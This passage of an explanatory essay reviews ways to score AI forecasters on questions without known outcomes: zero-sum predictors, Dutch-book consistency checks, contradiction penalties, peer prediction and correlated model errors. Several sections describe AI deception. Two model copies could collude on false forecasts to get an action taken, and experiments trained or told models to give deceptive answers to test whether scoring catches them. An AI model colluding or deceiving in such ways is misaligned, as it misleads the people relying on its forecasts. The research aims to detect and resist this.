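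The argument requires the predictors to know the same things. Suppose one of them still believes the old market prices, 60% and 20%, and reports them. The other can leave the bridge at 60%, put the tunnel at 61% and expect to win $38.17, just as the last trader did. Two copies of one AI model, given the same documents, should come much closer to knowing the same things than two people would.

However, copies may also be more likely to cooperate. If both care about something besides their scores, such as getting a particular action taken, they can give the same false forecasts without lowering either one's score, because the payments cancel when the forecasts match. A predictor that cared only about its score would break such an agreement, but the design does not protect against two predictors that share another goal.

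Hudson tested the idea by training models in a toy environment that rewarded *performative* predictions, which change the result they describe. Models trained on the zero-sum score did not learn to make them. In models that already made them, zero-sum training removed the behavior faster and more completely than just removing the reward for it. This is encouraging evidence that the incentive can shape what a model learns, but a toy environment can't show whether more capable models would find ways to cooperate.

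Hudson's scheme still needs someone to observe the outcome of the chosen action. If the predictors are paid only when humanity survives, each does best by reporting a 100% chance of survival for every action, so their competition provides no information.

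## Scoring language models on questions without known answers

A developer can reward an AI model during training, so nobody has to wait for a payout or survive to collect it. But the developer still has no outcome to score a forecast about the year 2100 against. Developers usually avoid such questions. *FutureWorld* (2026), for example, describes a system that trains models on questions due to be settled the next day and discards any whose outcome it can't retrieve.

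Two lines of research evaluate language models without known outcomes. One checks a single model's forecasts for contradictions, and the other scores models' answers against one another.

### Betting against contradictions

Researchers can ask a model thousands of related questions in separate sessions, so that its earlier answers can't influence later ones. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that an event will happen and, in another session, a 50% chance that it won't. An opponent who sold a $1 contract on the first outcome for 60 cents and one on the second for 50 cents would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, whatever happened. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*.

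At fixed prices, the opponent could repeat this trade for ever. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine the opponent trading under Hanson's market scoring rule, where prices move. At the usual $100 stakes, he does best to lower the first forecast from 60% to 55% and the second from 50% to 45%. If the event happens, he loses $8.61 on the first trade and gains $9.62 on the second. If it doesn't, he gains $11.66 and loses $10.65. He makes about $1 either way, and this guaranteed profit measures the contradiction. For a forecast p of the event and a forecast n of its negation, it is

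−$200 × ln[√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)].

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit reaches about this level. Their ten kinds of check include whether a model gives the same forecast when a question is reworded, and whether it rates an event as at least as likely as something that implies it.

A third kind of test compares conditional forecasts. Suppose a model gives artificial general intelligence a 60% chance of arriving by 2070, extinction a 5% chance if it does, and both a 1% chance. The first two answers imply a 3% chance of both, three times what the model gave. The model still passes, because the opponent can guarantee himself only 55 cents. The logarithmic score makes the test stricter near 0% and 100% than near 50%, but still too lenient for questions about extinction.

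### Do contradictions predict mistakes?

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models available in 2024. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 based on news articles, and compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that more contradictory forecasters were less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation on forecasting-site questions | Correlation on news questions |
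|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional forecasts | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, the general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy best, perhaps because a model can pass the negation check with simple subtraction. But the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting. So, as the researchers acknowledge, part of the correlation probably exists because better models do better at most things.

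All these questions had answers by the end of August 2024. To test longer forecasts, the researchers had a model write 900 questions due to be settled by the end of 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They turned these into 3,000 checks. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones, but only 7% of those in which one event implied another.

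Nobody yet knows whether the more consistent models are also more accurate on these questions. The answers in 2028 could help test this if researchers have kept forecasts from enough models. But the test would cover forecasts made about three years ahead, which is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models on forecasts of the next day's stock returns. They looked for the best combination of bets against all of a model's forecasts at once and measured the guaranteed profit per dollar staked. For forecasts of 60% and 50%, the profit would be 5 cents. The tested models' results ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent to 20 cents for the least. The rank correlation between this profit and the Brier score was 0.91, although the models differed far less in accuracy than in consistency. Some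 models may have seen the returns during training, which would have improved both scores and so exaggerated the link between them.

The researchers also asked one model about single-day returns two, five and ten years later, assuming the stock was still trading. Its contradictions were three to four times as large as in its next-day forecasts, but no larger at ten years than at two. This shows that the method works without outcomes, but it doesn't show that the ten-year forecasts are any good.

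### Consistent and wrong

De Finetti proved in 1937 that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of forecasts if they all fit a single probability distribution, even an absurd one. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes several of their checks, including the one on negation. That forecaster would fail the conditional check, because their forecasts for A and for B given A multiply to 25%, but they give 50% for A and B both happening.

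Consistency checks can't settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. A superforecaster who gives extinction from AI a 0.38% chance and survival a 99.62% chance is consistent, and so is an expert who gives them 3% and 97%. Both groups also gave extinction a lower chance than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, as consistency requires.

Removing a contradiction guarantees a better total score on the related questions, but the improvement may be tiny. In the first example, moving the forecasts to 55% and 45% improves their combined logarithmic score by about $1, whether or not the event happens. If the event's true probability is 90%, moving them to 90% and 10% would improve the expected score by another $58.

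The guarantee also applies only to the questions taken together, so an individual forecast can still get worse. This happens if the forecast for an event moves from 60% to 55% and the event then occurs. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that removed its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had used to remove them, but not reliably more accurate.

A change of procedure can also make forecasts more consistent without adding knowledge. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 forecasts about a stock in a single session, the contradictions almost disappeared. When they asked for the forecasts separately and mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, the contradictions grew. Consistency across separate sessions is better evidence of a stable view than consistency within one session, though the view may still be wrong.

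### Training with fewer answers

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using the profit from the best Dutch book against a model as a penalty in training. A developer could then generate any number of related questions about the distant future and penalize contradictions without knowing the answers. Andrews stresses that this can only supplement other training, because a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible beliefs.

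In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this. They had a model write questions related to each original one, such as its negation or a stricter version of it. A forecaster based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered all the questions and gave its reasons. They then trained a smaller model to read and revise these answers. They penalized contradictions across all the questions, but used Brier scores only on the original ones, whose outcomes they knew. They compared the result with simpler methods.

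| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in contradictions among forecasts that should total 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model was the most accurate, mostly because it had access to the reasons behind each forecast. Without those reasons, its improvement shrank to 2.7%. Since the researchers also trained the model on real outcomes, the experiment doesn't show that penalizing contradictions alone would improve accuracy.

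Training on outcomes may make models more consistent. According to Andrews, the model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) produced fewer contradictions on Paleka and colleagues' checks after training on questions with known answers, although it was not trained to pass those checks. This is mildly encouraging for long-range questions, but it doesn't establish whether accuracy on them also improved.

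Other rewards that don't have to wait for an outcome depend on someone else's judgment. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes training on market prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in return for less variance. Prices are less noisy than single outcomes, but a model trained on them also learns the market's mistakes, and no market has a trustworthy price on extinction. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses rewarding a model's reasoning according to a list of criteria. This avoids rewarding lucky guesses, but on extinction it would reward whatever reasoning whoever wrote the list considers good, and the specialists disagree about that.

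### Models as one another's references

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Each round uses three models, called the source, the target and the expert. The expert estimates the probability that the target would give the answer it gave, then reads the source's answer and estimates that probability again. The source's score is the increase in the logarithm of the probability. Each participant serves as both source and target for every other participant, and answers without being told its role.

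The expert doesn't need to know much about the subject, since it only has to predict what another model wrote. If every participant gave the same stock answer, the expert could predict it without help and nobody would score any points. This removes the advantage that unanimous answers had in Miller and colleagues' method.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They call this assumption unrealistic and also prove a weaker result without it, which is that a model can gain very little by deceiving alone if the participants and experts are numerous and come from the same varied population. Neither proof covers models that deceive together.

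The researchers tested the method on about 37,000 exam questions in subjects from mathematics to law, and looked at the correct answers only afterwards. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to answers with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the grades of a judge model with 7 billion parameters restored less.

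Small experts generally resisted deception better when the participants were much larger. Ordinary judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who needs an informant to solve the case. The informant can then help the juror greatly by being honest or do great harm by lying, which makes honest and dishonest informants' scores easier to tell apart.

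In another test, the researchers told one copy of a model to answer honestly and another to deceive. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Expert | Participants with 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5) | Participants with 0.5 billion (Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion | 79% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 77% | 69% |
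| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 75% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67% | 58% |

The small experts did well, but the pattern was uneven, and the expert with 3 billion parameters was useless. The choice of expert matters even more when the aim is to find correct answers. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, correct answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but with one of 7 billion they tended to score lower. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers before choosing one. An organiser interested in extinction could run such tests only on other subjects, and would have to hope that the best expert there was also the best for extinction.

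Using this method to score forecasts of extinction would be risky, because its results varied greatly by subject. The correlation between models' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Forecasting extinction requires some technical reasoning, but it also requires judgments about politics and history, where the method did much worse.

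The method can also fail if too many participants deceive. With four participants and the Mistral expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants deceived. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two deceived, but results were mixed when three did.

### When models share mistakes

Models that answer honestly can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so pairs choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Among 349 models on another set, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

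Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, two people will often choose it independently. This explanation doesn't help with a question about 2100, because nobody knows which answer is the tempting mistake.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but choosing models from different companies only partly solves the problem. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and, where known, design. An organiser who picks the most accurate models for a panel will therefore tend to pick models that make the same mistakes.

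Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If n forecasts are equally noisy and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted a vacancy and compared the ratings with human ones. For typical models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. If forecasts of extinction were as closely correlated, 45 models would be worth about one and a half independent ones. The real figure could be lower, because any oddity in the human ratings would make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

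One of the main assumptions behind Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's market is that participants' evidence is independent given the outcome. Filling the market with language models would violate this assumption because the models share errors. Qiu and colleagues' proof instead requires a shared prior. Shared errors don't in themselves give a model an incentive to deceive, but they make it less safe to infer that an honest answer is true.

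Suppose most leading models have learned the same mistaken argument about engineered viruses, but the small expert has never encountered it. A source that repeats the argument helps the expert predict the target's answer and scores high. A source that avoids the mistake gives a better answer but may help less and score lower. Qiu and colleagues expect well-informed sources to score well anyway, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But this helps the expert only if the source's answer also describes the mistake. The large gap in ability that exposes deception also makes it harder for the expert to tell whether models agree because they share knowledge or because they share an error.

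Qiu and colleagues partly addressed this concern by mixing equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three companies, and found the same advantage for small experts. This result makes it unlikely that the method simply rewards resemblance to the majority or to models of the same family, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three families share.

Using the best available model as a judge doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions the judge had got wrong. If one model forecast extinction better than all the others, such a judge would tend to underrate it.
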